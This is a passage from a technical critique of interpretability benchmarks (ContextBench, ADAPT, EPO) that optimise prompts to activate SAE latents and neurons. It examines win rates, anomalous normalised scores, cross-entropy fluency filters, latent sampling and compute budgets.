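A win rate also depends on how the researchers handled ties and missing results. In ContextBench, EPO beats EPO-Assist on 38% of latents and loses on 57%, and neither is ahead on the remaining 5%. In Cardoso and colleagues' table for 486 latents, the two figures for each pair of methods add up to 100%, except for ADAPT and BEAST, where they add up to 96.8%. This could mean that this pair had sixteen ties and the others had none, or that one of the figures is wrong. It makes little difference here, because ADAPT wins at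 least 84% of the time either way. Graham and colleagues also count only prompts within a certain range of cross-entropy. If a method has no such prompt for a latent, they leave it out of the comparison on that latent, so each pair of methods is compared on its own subset of latents.

The same filter affects their means. They report a mean of 3.11 for EPO, apparently over 754 prompts for 101 latents, so a latent with many acceptable prompts counts more than a latent with one. Averaging within each latent first would weight all latents equally.

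### Impossible values in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues write that they normalise activations by dividing them by the maximum activation from training corpus examples. By that definition, corpus examples should never score above 1, and the best example for each latent should score exactly 1. Yet the corpus examples that pass the cross-entropy filter range from −1.77 to 35.38, with a mean of 0.85, in their summary of results for 102 Gemma Scope latents. Without the filter, the lowest value is −3.3. They do not explain these numbers.

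Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, so a latent's activation is never negative, and neither is the ratio of two activations. At least one of the two numbers in each negative score must therefore be something else, such as a pre-activation. If the corpus maximum is positive and comes from the same examples, measured in the same way, no score can exceed 1. For latents with scores above 1, the numerator and denominator were probably measured differently or came from different texts.

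Any further explanation is conjecture. The evaluation code may recompute the activation of each corpus example but divide it by the maximum stored on Neuronpedia. The recomputed and stored activations would then differ if the code left out the bias, used a different scale, or cut the passages short and so removed context that the latent needs. For a latent with a small stored maximum, even a moderate difference would produce a very large score. This would fit the way the extreme values cluster. The 35.38 comes from a group of two latents whose corpus examples have an average score of 11.18, higher than any search method achieves on that group. In another group, of eleven latents, a corpus example reaches 11.19.

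The scores for average activation look even worse. Over all outputs, they range from −182 to 651 for EPO and from −95 to 38 for the corpus examples. The cause could again be that activations were read before the nonlinearity, though this is a guess. The pre-activation is usually negative at tokens where the latent is off, so a long passage with one strong token may have an average close to zero or below it. Dividing by such an average makes the scores huge and can change their sign.

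The win rates are probably safer than the means. Graham and colleagues read activations the same way for the corpus examples, the GPT-4o prompts and the optimised prompts, and dividing them all by the same number reverses their order only if that number is negative. The means also depend on the divisor's size, so EPO-Inpainting's mean score of 3.79, the highest in the benchmark's main setting, does not establish that its prompts activate latents nearly four times as strongly as the best corpus text. Graham and colleagues have released their code, so recomputing the scores for the two latents behind the 35.38 would be a good way to find out how far the means are wrong.

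## Deciding whether fluency should count

The scores described so far don't depend on whether a prompt is readable. A jumble of word fragments and a readable sentence get the same activation ratio if both have an activation of 40. Cardoso and colleagues compare methods on this basis, while Graham and colleagues discard the unreadable prompts first. This choice can decide which method wins, because much of EPO's search is directed at fluency, while GCG doesn't optimise for it at all.

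### What cross-entropy measures

Both groups measure fluency with the same average cross-entropy that EPO penalises. Suppose a language model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. Each token's surprise is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61. The cross-entropy is the average of these, 2.25. If the last token had a probability of one in a million instead, the average would rise to 4.55, so a single unlikely token can double the cross-entropy of a short text.

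Some papers report perplexity, which is $e^{H}$ for a text with a cross-entropy of $H$. The first text has a perplexity of 9.5, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between nine or ten equally likely tokens. Thompson and colleagues use both scales. Cross-entropies of 3, 6 and 9 correspond to perplexities of about 20, 400 and 8,100. If a model gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability, any text would have a cross-entropy of 10.8. The most strongly activating prompt for neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B has a cross-entropy of 12.0, so its tokens are less likely, on average, than if the model had given every token the same probability.

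Cross-entropy is good at exposing badly garbled text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026), which is about judging text reconstructed after transmission, suggests perplexity for this purpose, though only as a supporting measure. Cross-entropy is less good at ranking texts that are all more or less grammatical. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have a higher perplexity than long ones, that repeated passages lower it and that punctuation can change it a lot. Among the generated texts discussed in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one made up of repetitions and one in very simple language have the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that uses the word "carrot" to describe a sound has the highest.

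Rare words are a particular problem for feature visualisation. In a 12-token prompt, a token with a probability of one in a million adds 1.15 to the cross-entropy all by itself. If a latent responds to an obscure name, every prompt that contains the name pays this price, however natural the rest of it is. *GenAug* (2020) uses a score called SLOR that corrects for this by comparing each token's probability in context with its overall frequency $p(t_i)$:

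$$\text{SLOR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})}{p(t_i)}$$

A sentence about Zimbabwe is then not penalised merely because "Zimbabwe" is a rarer word than "France". To penalise repetition, *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares a measure of how many of a text's word pairs are distinct and divides the result by the cross-entropy, so a repetitive text scores badly even if it is predictable. Thompson, Graham, Cardoso and their colleagues all use plain cross-entropy.

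The first token of a prompt is also hard to score for fluency, because nothing comes before it. In some published EPO runs on SAE latents, the model gave high probabilities to fragments such as "increa" and "secon" at the start of a text, so the fluency penalty led the optimiser to put them in the first position.

### A frontier, a cut-off or a penalty

Because EPO produces a Pareto frontier, researchers can decide how much fluency is worth after the search. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, use EPO to find prompts that, among other things, make chat models flatter the user less. They report results along the whole frontier without setting a minimum fluency. Their strongest prompts were often fragments in several languages, so they treat low cross-entropy as a sign that a prompt is close to the model's training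 data, without claiming that people can read it. When they started the search from a phrase like "Please answer honestly" instead of random tokens, the prompts were more fluent and lost little of their effect.

A frontier gives the most information, but it can't always rank two methods. If one method gets stronger activations from readable prompts and the other from gibberish, their frontiers cross and neither is ahead overall. To rank them, one has to fix a level of fluency and compare activations there, as a cut-off does.

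The cut-off can matter a great deal. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B and published all the prompts on each frontier. The highest activation that survives depends on the limit as follows:

| Neuron | Cross-entropy below 4.6 | Below 6 | Below 9 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
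| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 | 5.41 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 4.59 |

The strictest limit, a perplexity of 100, reduces the activation of the neuron in layer 17 by only a sixth, but reduces that of the neuron in layer 7 almost to zero. Small changes to the limit can matter too. The prompt that gives the neuron in layer 22 an activation of 4.84 has a cross-entropy of 5.93, so lowering the limit from 6 to 5.9 would exclude it and leave a best activation of 2.60.

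A penalty applied during the search changes which prompts the method finds, whereas a cut-off applied afterwards only decides which of them count. The penalty's strength depends on the scale of the activations. With a weight of 3, a prompt with a cross-entropy of 12 loses 24 points relative to a prompt with a cross-entropy of 4. That is more than half the activation of a latent that peaks at 40, but only 8% for a latent that peaks at 300. Thompson and colleagues warn that their weights suit targets on about the same scale as cross-entropy. The activations of SAE latents tend to grow from layer to layer, so a fixed weight is stricter in some layers than in others. Dividing each activation by the latent's top dataset activation before subtracting the penalty would mostly solve this.

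### Where to put the limit

Thompson and colleagues based their cross-entropy limit on real text. They measured 12-token slices of the Pile, the same length as their prompts, and found a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so they consider prompts below 6 to be reasonably within the range of ordinary text.

This limit is specific to the length and the model. The mean is as high as 3.7 partly because 12 tokens provide little context, and it falls as the text gets longer. A limit for 36-token prompts, the length Graham and colleagues use for latents, should therefore be lower. Models also split text into tokens differently. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as Pythia's, so the same sentence usually becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict.

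Graham and colleagues accept prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They write that they chose these bounds to match the range they observed in human-written text, but they give no distribution. They set the lower bound because, they say, very low values often indicate that a prompt repeats the same word.

Both bounds look questionable next to the figures from the Pile, even allowing for the different model. The upper bound is nearly five standard deviations above the mean for 12-token slices. It would admit "WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un", which has a cross-entropy of 8.7 under Pythia-12B. The lower bound, 3, is well inside the typical range. If the Pile's values are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of ordinary 12-token slices fall below it, and the share should be larger for longer texts.

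The number of outputs that pass the filter points the same way. These are the counts for the 102 Gemma latents in ContextBench, with maximum activation as the target:

| Source of the text | Outputs | Between 3 and 9 | Share kept | Latents covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 838 | 754 | 90% | 101 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 968 | 831 | 86% | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 948 | 811 | 86% | 101 |
| Top dataset examples | 1,011 | 803 | 79% | 99 |
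| GPT-4o | 612 | 261 | 43% | 75 |
| GCG | 306 | 124 | 41% | 80 |

The filter keeps only 124 of GCG's 306 outputs, as expected for a method that ignores fluency, and leaves none for 22 latents. More surprisingly, it removes GPT-4o's prompts at almost the same rate. GPT-4o writes grammatical English, so most of its rejected prompts were presumably too predictable. Some may have been repetitive, but the lower bound doesn't separate repetition from plain prose. It would be better to replace the lower bound with a direct check for repetition, such as counting distinct word pairs.

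A fluency filter can also reverse a comparison between methods. In ContextBench's story task, a method rewrites one sentence of a story to make a chosen word a more likely continuation. Graham and colleagues tried EPO-Assist on this task with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o version had the larger average effect, 2.18 against 1.71, but its average cross-entropy was 8.46, close to the filter's upper bound of 9, compared with 5.38 for the GPT-4o-mini version. When they counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the GPT-4o-mini version won 60% of the time.

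### Does cross-entropy agree with human readers?

Graham and colleagues tested cross-entropy against human judgement. Five annotators rated the fluency of 80 texts, 20 each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (completely unnatural) to 5 (perfectly natural). The annotators agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 for their average ratings. The Spearman correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, so the two put the texts in almost the same order.

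That is a very strong result, but all the texts came from the story task. Each was a sentence meant to fit into a short story, not a prompt optimised for a latent, so the annotators never rated the kind of text to which the filter applies in the latent experiments. They also rated no text produced by GCG. The description of the rating study includes EPO-Inpainting, although Graham and colleagues say elsewhere that they left that method out of the story task, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

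Mixing methods probably raised the correlation. In Graham and colleagues' printed example, GPT-4o's sentence is the most predictable, followed by EPO-Assist's and then EPO's. If this order is typical, much of the 0.94 could come from telling good methods from bad ones, which is easier than ranking the outputs of a single method. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) reports both kinds of agreement for systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones. The correlation between automatic fluency scores and human ratings was 0.96 across eight systems, but 0.52 across 320 individual texts. The two figures use different coefficients, and the second usually gives lower values on the same data, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Calculating the correlation within each of ContextBench's four groups of 20 texts would show how much mixing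 methods matters.

The check doesn't support the lower bound of 3 either. If very predictable texts had often been repetitive, the annotators should have rated them lower, and the correlation could hardly have reached 0.94. Either few of the 80 texts had a very low cross-entropy, or the ones that did were fluent.

### What fluency costs on random directions

A limit on cross-entropy can change whether optimised prompts beat real text. With no limit, Thompson and colleagues found that EPO's best prompts aligned the residual stream more closely with random vectors than the best texts from 100 million tokens of the Pile did. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus texts aligned slightly more closely, although the two distributions were broadly similar.

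They applied no limit to the corpus texts, reasoning that real text is in distribution by definition. This gives the corpus a small advantage. If the values are roughly normal, about 2% of 12-token slices should have a cross-entropy above 5.9, or around 190,000 non-overlapping slices in 100 million tokens. Some of the winning texts may be among them, since a list of part numbers or a badly scanned page could push the residual stream in an unusual direction. A fairer test would apply the same limit to both sides. The corpus scan also had far more attempts, with over eight million separate slices compared with the 76,800 prompts EPO tries in a run.

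Thompson and colleagues also asked how much alignment they had to give up to get fluent text. For each vector, they took all the prompts whose alignment was within a set distance of the best and picked the most fluent. When that distance was three standard deviations of the alignments of random prompts, the chosen prompts had cross-entropies distributed very much like those of text from the Pile.

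These results may not carry over to features that a model has learned. A random vector need not correspond to anything in text, so the experiment mainly measures how well a prompt can steer the residual stream. For neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to phrases like "for example", EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the strongest examples from 500 million tokens, even at an ordinary level of fluency (a cross-entropy of about 4). However, those prompts came from sixty runs on one neuron, many more than a researcher would normally do.

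### The dispute over fluency

Graham and colleagues say they want fluent prompts because these are more likely to occur when people use the model, harder to detect, more revealing of the underlying mechanisms and more likely to represent general patterns. The benchmark is based on these claims but does not test them. Being hard to detect matters to someone trying to get a prompt past a filter, but not to a researcher studying a latent.

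The argument about real use is stronger, but cross-entropy supports it less directly than it seems to. Under the model's own probabilities, a 12-token text with a cross-entropy of 3.7 is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as one with a cross-entropy of 12. Even so, the fluent text has a probability of only about $10^{-19}$, so nobody should expect to see that exact prompt in use. The part of the prompt that activates the feature is what needs to occur in real text, and the cross-entropy of the whole prompt is a poor guide to whether it does. Gibberish can contain a trigger that people type every day, such as the misspelling "exmaple". However, a reader has to find the trigger, which is easier in a sentence than in a jumble. Thompson and colleagues remark that a larger fluency model makes prompts easier to understand, but they give no ratings to support this.

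Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is needed. They think researchers borrowed the requirement from work on jailbreaks, where it makes more sense. A jailbreak targets a behaviour, which a prompt can bring about in several ways, such as suppressing refusal or diverting the model's attention. A search that targets a latent already specifies exactly which part of the model to affect, so it doesn't need fluency to be specific.

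This is right about the target, but it doesn't address how a prompt activates it. Different prompts can activate the same latent through different computations in earlier layers, and some of these may have little to do with what the latent normally represents. Cardoso and colleagues themselves point out that latents overlap and can interfere, especially at lower activations. Favouring fluent prompts might keep a search away from these unrelated computations, though nobody has shown that it does.

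They also tested whether a fluency penalty helps GCG find prompts with higher activations. It could help if the strings where GCG gets stuck are mostly gibberish and a preference for ordinary text steers the search around them. They reran GCG with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 on 50 latents from the last three of their six layers, favouring latents on which GCG had done badly. Larger weights gave lower activations across the whole set. The choice of latents makes this result more convincing, because some of GCG's bad results must have been bad luck, so a rerun should do a little better on those latents even if the penalty makes no difference.

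The experiment is evidence against using a constant fluency penalty to help GCG, but it doesn't show that fluency is useless. The penalty was active from the first iteration, so it both changed the search and moved the optimum towards text with a lower activation. The results don't separate these two effects, but a test that applied the penalty early to steer the search and removed it for the last iterations could. Activation also doesn't measure readability, although in a separate study with a weight of 1, human raters found the penalised prompts no easier to interpret. The same weights would probably do more damage in early layers, because activations tend to be lower there.

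ADAPT still encourages fluency, since it draws many of its tokens from the model's own predictions and applies a penalty late in the search, with a maximum weight of 3 in the published experiments. Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG usually reaches higher activations when it starts from text the model has written than from random tokens. Starting from fluent text and proposing likely tokens may therefore help, even if subtracting a penalty from the beginning does not. They don't report results for ADAPT without its penalty, so we don't know whether the late penalty helps, harms or has no effect.

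## Choosing the target features, reference points and computing budget

A method that does well on a latent that responds to a single word may do badly on one that needs a paragraph of context. The choice of latents can therefore decide which method wins, as can each method's computing budget. The two largest comparisons are ContextBench and ADAPT. Graham and colleagues posted ContextBench in June 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026 under a longer title. Cardoso and colleagues posted ADAPT as a preprint in February 2026. Its pages carry an ICML 2025 proceedings footer, which probably came with a template, since that conference took place seven months earlier. No later benchmark of this kind seems to have appeared by October 2026.

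### The latents in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues picked 205 latents by hand from two public collections of SAEs. One collection covers Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents per SAE, and the other covers Llama 3.1 8B, with eight times as many. They used only the later layers, from 15 upwards in Gemma and from 14 upwards in Llama. They graded each latent as low, medium or high on three properties that they expected to affect the difficulty of a search:

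- Activation density is the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
- Vocabulary diversity is the range of tokens that activate it, from a single word to many related concepts.
- Locality describes how the activation is spread over a text. A latent for question marks is local, one for questions that start with "Why" is regional, and one for fictional text is global.

For Gemma, low-density latents activate on less than 0.1% of tokens and high-density latents on more than 0.5%. The limits for Llama are about an eighth of these because its SAEs are larger. Graham and colleagues give no numerical rule for the other two properties, so another team could reuse their grades but could not grade new latents in exactly the same way.

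They also removed latents that are active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens, because results for a latent that is almost always on or almost always off are hard to interpret. According to Neuronpedia, its top examples for the layer 25 SAE come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. A latent at the lower limit is active on only about 47 of those tokens, so its top example is a weak reference value, which is a good reason to exclude it. The drawback is that optimisation could help most with these rarely active latents.

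The three properties give 27 combinations, and Graham and colleagues looked for at least two latents in each. The resulting set is uneven, with 21 latents that have medium density, low diversity and a local activation, but only four in each of seven other combinations. About a quarter of the latents are both local and low in diversity, so an average over the set gives a lot of weight to latents that detect particular words.

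The published counts for the 27 combinations add up to 207 instead of 205. The counts for low-density, medium-diversity and regional latents each add up to two more than the totals Graham and colleagues list separately. Only one combination belongs to all three groups, so its count should probably be six instead of eight.

More seriously, the detailed results cover only 102 latents, all from Gemma. The main table of win rates doesn't state its scope, but all except one of its percentages match those in the appendix for the 102 Gemma latents, so it seems to cover the same set. Cardoso and colleagues, who cite ContextBench under its earlier title, also describe it as a set of 102 Gemma latents. Graham and colleagues may have added the Llama latents later without repeating every analysis. The published results don't show whether the ranking of methods holds for Llama. Even for Gemma, 13 of the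 27 combinations contain only two latents each, too few to say which method is best for any of those combinations.

### The latents in ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues used the same three properties but computed scores for them instead of relying on judgement. They scored the first 1,000 latents in each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B (3, 7, 11, 17, 21 and 25) and sampled 486 of them. Using the first 1,000 is harmless because the order of latents within an SAE has no meaning.

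They took density directly from Neuronpedia. The other two scores use the latent's $N$ top dataset examples. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is the activation at token $i$ of example $j$, then

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_i a_i^{(j)}}{\sum_i a_i^{(j)}}$$

If $t_j$ is the most strongly activating token in example $j$, then

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{\big|\{\text{lowercase}(t_1), \dots, \text{lowercase}(t_N)\}\big|}{N}$$

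Here is an invented latent with four top examples:

| Example | Activations above zero | Strongest token | Peak divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | bit | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5, 20 | little | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10, 30, 10 | Bit | 0.6 |
| 4 | 16, 4 | bit | 0.8 |

Its locality is the average of the last column, 0.8. Its diversity is 0.5 because the four strongest tokens include only two different words, ignoring capitalisation.

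Both formulas can give misleading results. Suppose a latent fires only on semicolons, and its top examples are passages of code with ten semicolons each, all with the same activation. Its locality is 0.1, the same as for a latent equally active on every word of a ten-word phrase, although a person would call the semicolon latent local. The diversity score uses only one token from each example, so a latent that responds to five words but most strongly to "syn" may appear to respond to "syn" alone. The score also ignores meaning, so four synonyms score as high as four unrelated words.

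Cardoso and colleagues divided each score into three levels by percentile, which again gives 27 bins, and sampled from every bin. They report taking four latents per bin, "yielding a total of 81 per layer". The correct number is almost certainly three per bin, which gives 81 per layer and 486 in all, whereas four would give 108 per layer and 648 in all.

Sampling equally from every bin gives unusual latents more weight than they have in the SAE. If 200 of a layer's 1,000 latents fall into one bin and 10 into another, and the researcher takes three from each, a latent in the smaller bin is twenty times as likely to be chosen. This is useful for finding out where a method fails. To estimate how well the method does on a typical latent of the layer, one would have to weight each bin's average result $\bar{R}_b$ by the number of latents $N_b$ in it:

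$$\bar{R} = \sum_{b=1}^{27} \frac{N_b}{1000}\, \bar{R}_b$$

For example, if a method has an average activation ratio of 1.0 in a bin of 200 latents and 0.4 in a bin of 10, the plain average of the two bins is 0.70, but the average over all 210 latents is 0.97. Cardoso and colleagues don't mention any weighting, so their averages probably describe the balanced sample rather than the whole SAE.

### Hand-picking or sampling

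Hand-picking lets researchers include latents they particularly care about. Graham and colleagues looked for "interesting" and diverse ones, including latents for emojis, programming languages and refusals to answer. A random sample of a few hundred might contain no refusal latent. But people tend to find a latent interesting when they can tell what it responds to. A benchmark without unclear latents can make every method look better than it would on the next latent a researcher wants to understand. The bias may also favour some methods. For instance, a language model that writes prompts from a description should do best on latents that are easy to describe.

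Stratified sampling, as in ADAPT, keeps latents that nobody can explain. It also includes early layers, which ContextBench leaves out. However, Cardoso and colleagues tested only one model and one SAE size, and they don't report removing very common or very rare latents. Their scores also depend on Neuronpedia's top examples, so a latent may end up in the wrong bin if its main trigger is missing from Neuronpedia's corpus.

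Thompson and colleagues chose their six neurons by an even simpler rule, taking neuron 0 in layer 2, neuron 1 in layer 7, neuron 2 in layer 12 and so on. Six neurons are too few to compare methods, but the rule meant that nobody could pick them for their good results. Neither of the larger sets contains neurons, so it is unclear whether a ranking of methods on SAE latents would also apply to neurons.

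The number of target latents limits how small a difference between methods an evaluation can detect. For two evenly matched methods and $N$ independent latents, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about $0.98/\sqrt{N}$. That is roughly ten percentage points for ContextBench's 102 Gemma latents, four for ADAPT's 486, and eleven for the 81 latents in a single ADAPT layer.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew two smaller sets of 50 latents for follow-up experiments. The set they used to test fluency penalties over-represents latents that GCG had done badly on. This makes it less suitable for comparing GCG with another method, because the other method's worst latents had no such extra chance of being chosen.

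### Reference points

The published studies compare optimised prompts with four kinds of text:

| Reference text | What it controls for | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | How strongly the feature responds by chance | Thompson and colleagues |
| Top dataset examples | What a corpus search would find anyway | All three studies |
| Human-written text | What a person can write without a search | ContextBench, story task |
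| GPT-4o's text, from a description and top examples | What one can do with existing knowledge of the feature | ContextBench |

Random prompts are a fair control only if there are as many of them as the search tries. Thompson and colleagues drew 1,024 per direction, while one EPO run tries 76,800 candidates. If alignments followed a normal distribution, the best of 1,024 random prompts would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 76,800 about 4.3, so a search could gain about one standard deviation just from making more attempts. EPO's lead over random prompts is too large for this to explain, but it might explain much of a weaker method's lead. Neither ContextBench nor ADAPT reports results for random prompts.

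Top dataset examples are the most useful reference because researchers would otherwise read those instead of optimised prompts. However, the two larger studies take their examples from Neuronpedia, which uses only 4.7 million tokens for the layer 25 SAE. This is less than 1% of the text that Thompson and colleagues searched for their neurons, so the top examples are easier for optimised prompts to match or beat.

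Text length has the opposite effect and favours the corpus passages, which can have up to 128 tokens, whereas the standard prompt has 10 in ADAPT and 36 in ContextBench. A latent for French text or for a topic may need more words to become fully active than fit in ten tokens. One could check this by cutting each corpus passage down to the ten tokens that end at its peak and measuring the activation again. If the activation drops sharply, a low activation ratio may be due to the short prompt rather than a poor search.

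The GPT-4o baseline is meant to show whether a search needs access to the model's internals. GPT-4o receives Neuronpedia's description of the latent and its top examples, ranked by activation, and writes one or two fluent sentences that should activate it. GPT-4o gets no feedback on how strongly its sentences activate the latent, whereas EPO uses gradients and also measures every candidate and keeps the best. Any difference in their results could therefore come from the gradients, the feedback or both. To separate the two, one could give GPT-4o the activation of each sentence and let it revise many times. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so a newer language model might do considerably better.

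### How much computing each method gets

A search that tries more prompts will usually find a higher activation, even if it isn't a better search. These are the main settings in the two studies:

| Setting | ContextBench: EPO and variants | ContextBench: GCG | ADAPT study: GCG | ADAPT study: EPO | ADAPT study: BEAST | ADAPT study: ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 150 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 25, after a beam search |
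| Prompts kept at once | 8 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 128 | 10 or 20 |
| New candidates per prompt | Not stated | Not stated | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Prompt length in tokens | 36 | 36 | 10 | 8–15 | 10 | 10 |
| Fluency weight | Several values | None | None | 0.1 to 15 | None | Rises towards 3 |

In ContextBench, each method starts three times per latent, from different pieces of web text. GCG keeps one prompt, while EPO keeps eight. If both try the same number of candidates per prompt, EPO tries eight times as many in total. It also returns more prompts to choose the best from. If two methods are equally good, but one gets a single attempt at each latent and the other gets eight independent attempts, the second will have the higher activation on eight latents out of nine (89%). EPO's real advantage is smaller because its eight prompts are closely related and have different fluency weights, but a win over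 GCG still doesn't prove that EPO searches more efficiently.

The output counts suggest that GCG's budget changed between experiments. For maximum activation, ContextBench lists 306 outputs from GCG, one for each of three runs on 102 latents. For average activation it lists 2,391, or about 23 per latent, close to the 24 expected if each run had kept eight prompts. Graham and colleagues mention only a population of one. GCG compares much better with the EPO methods on average activation than on maximum activation, and a larger population could be part of the reason.

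In the ADAPT study, the advantage between GCG and EPO is reversed. GCG improves six prompts independently, and Cardoso and colleagues report the best one. EPO also keeps six prompts, but they may soon become nearly identical. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge this and liken EPO to a single-prompt GCG run with extra effort put into fluency.

EPO also gets far less computing in the ADAPT study than Thompson and colleagues gave it. Six prompts with 32 candidates each over 50 iterations make 9,600 candidates, an eighth of the number in the original experiments. Thompson and colleagues say they chose their settings for variety and exploration instead of fast convergence. They found that shortlists of fewer than 512 tokens per position sped up convergence but made the prompts much less fluent. The ADAPT study kept the shortlist of 512 but cut the iterations from 300 to 50, which probably hurts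 EPO. The damage may be limited, though, because much of the late progress in the run that Thompson and colleagues show was at low cross-entropy, which Cardoso and colleagues don't score.

ADAPT seems to try many more prompts than GCG. Its main loop produces about 12,000 candidates on average. If each of its three beams holds 30 prompts and grows to ten tokens, the beam search adds about 26,000, on top of 5,000 starting sequences. The total would be around 43,000, compared with 9,600 for GCG and 41,000 for BEAST. Many of ADAPT's candidates are shorter than ten tokens and need no backward pass, so the relative difference in computing is smaller than the difference in candidate counts. ADAPT may well be the better method, but the study doesn't show how GCG would do with four times as many candidates.

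Run time would be the fairest basis for a comparison, but Cardoso and colleagues give only one figure, about 80 seconds per run on an A40 GPU, and don't break it down by method. Thompson and colleagues took about 200 seconds to try eight times as many candidates as GCG does in the ADAPT study, on a model six times as large, so run times evidently depend a lot on the implementation. For ContextBench, Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per EPO step on an RTX A6000, or about 160 seconds per run and eight minutes for the three runs on one latent. They call the overhead of the extra language models negligible. That is true of LLaDA, which adds at most 4%, but calls to GPT-4o can add as much as 13%.

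Prompt length also matters. A prompt with 36 positions has 3.6 times as many possible single-token swaps as one with ten, so a search that picks positions at random tries fewer swaps at the one token that matters most to a local latent. A global latent, however, benefits from the extra context. A fair test would give all methods the same prompt length, hardware and starting texts, and plot the best activation found so far against elapsed time. Readers could then choose a method based on whether they have a minute or an hour per latent.

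## What the published comparisons found and why they disagree

Thompson and colleagues introduced EPO but left comparisons with other methods to future work. ContextBench and the ADAPT study have since made such comparisons. GCG and EPO are the only search methods included in both, and the two studies rank them in opposite orders. In ContextBench's main setting, EPO reaches a higher activation than GCG on more than 90% of latents. In the ADAPT study, GCG beats EPO on almost two-thirds of latents.

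### Win rates and means in ContextBench

Graham and colleagues compare the highest activation each method reaches with prompts whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. This table gives the percentage of latents on which the method in the row beats the one in the column:

| | Top dataset examples | GPT-4o | GCG | EPO | EPO-Assist | EPO-Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top dataset examples | – | 81.3 | 31.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
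| GPT-4o | 17.3 | – | 17.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| GCG | 68.8 | 82.1 | – | 6.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| EPO | 95.1 | 97.3 | 92.4 | – | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9 | 98.7 | 93.7 | 57.0 | – | 42.0 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 60.0 | 56.0 | – |

EPO's 95.1% win rate against the top dataset examples is probably a misprint for the 95.9% in the appendix. The appendix figure and the 4.1% in the opposite cell add up to 100%, and they fit 94 wins and 4 losses on 98 latents.

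EPO's result against GCG is consistent with 73 wins, 5 losses and a tie on 79 latents. The comparison excludes the other latents, nearly always because GCG had no prompt in the accepted range, so GCG's missing results don't count as losses. The 95% confidence interval for EPO's win rate is 86.2% to 97.5%, so chance can't explain the lead.

GPT-4o does badly even against the corpus examples, which it had seen before writing its prompts. Misleading descriptions are one reason. Graham and colleagues show a latent that fires mostly on the number "1", for which Neuronpedia's description pointed GPT-4o in the wrong direction. The fluency filter seems to be another reason. GPT-4o's mean normalised activation is 0.45 within the range and 0.68 over all its prompts. If both are plain averages, the 351 prompts that the filter removed had a mean of about 0.85, almost twice that of the prompts it kept.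 Even so, 0.68 is far below the mean of any search method:

| Source of the text | Mean, cross-entropy 3–9 | 95% interval | Mean, all outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 2.51–3.85 | 3.33 | 2.66–4.14 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 2.80–4.47 | 3.54 | 2.85–4.34 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.02–4.70 | 3.81 | 3.01–4.73 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 1.54–2.82 | 2.18 | 1.70–2.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.36–0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.98 |
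| Top dataset examples | 0.85 | 0.50–1.49 | 0.80 | 0.51–1.31 |

These means include the impossible values discussed earlier, so their absolute size says little.

Graham and colleagues conclude that EPO-Inpainting performs best, but the evidence for ranking the three EPO variants is weak. Their intervals overlap heavily in the table of means, although direct comparisons are more sensitive because all three methods ran on the same latents. In those comparisons, EPO-Inpainting's 60% against plain EPO has an interval of 50.5% to 69.6%, which only just excludes an even split. The intervals for EPO-Assist against EPO and for EPO-Inpainting against EPO-Assist both include 50%. EPO-Inpainting is probably somewhat better than plain EPO on these latents, but it is unclear which of the two new variants is better.

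### Which latents gain most from a search

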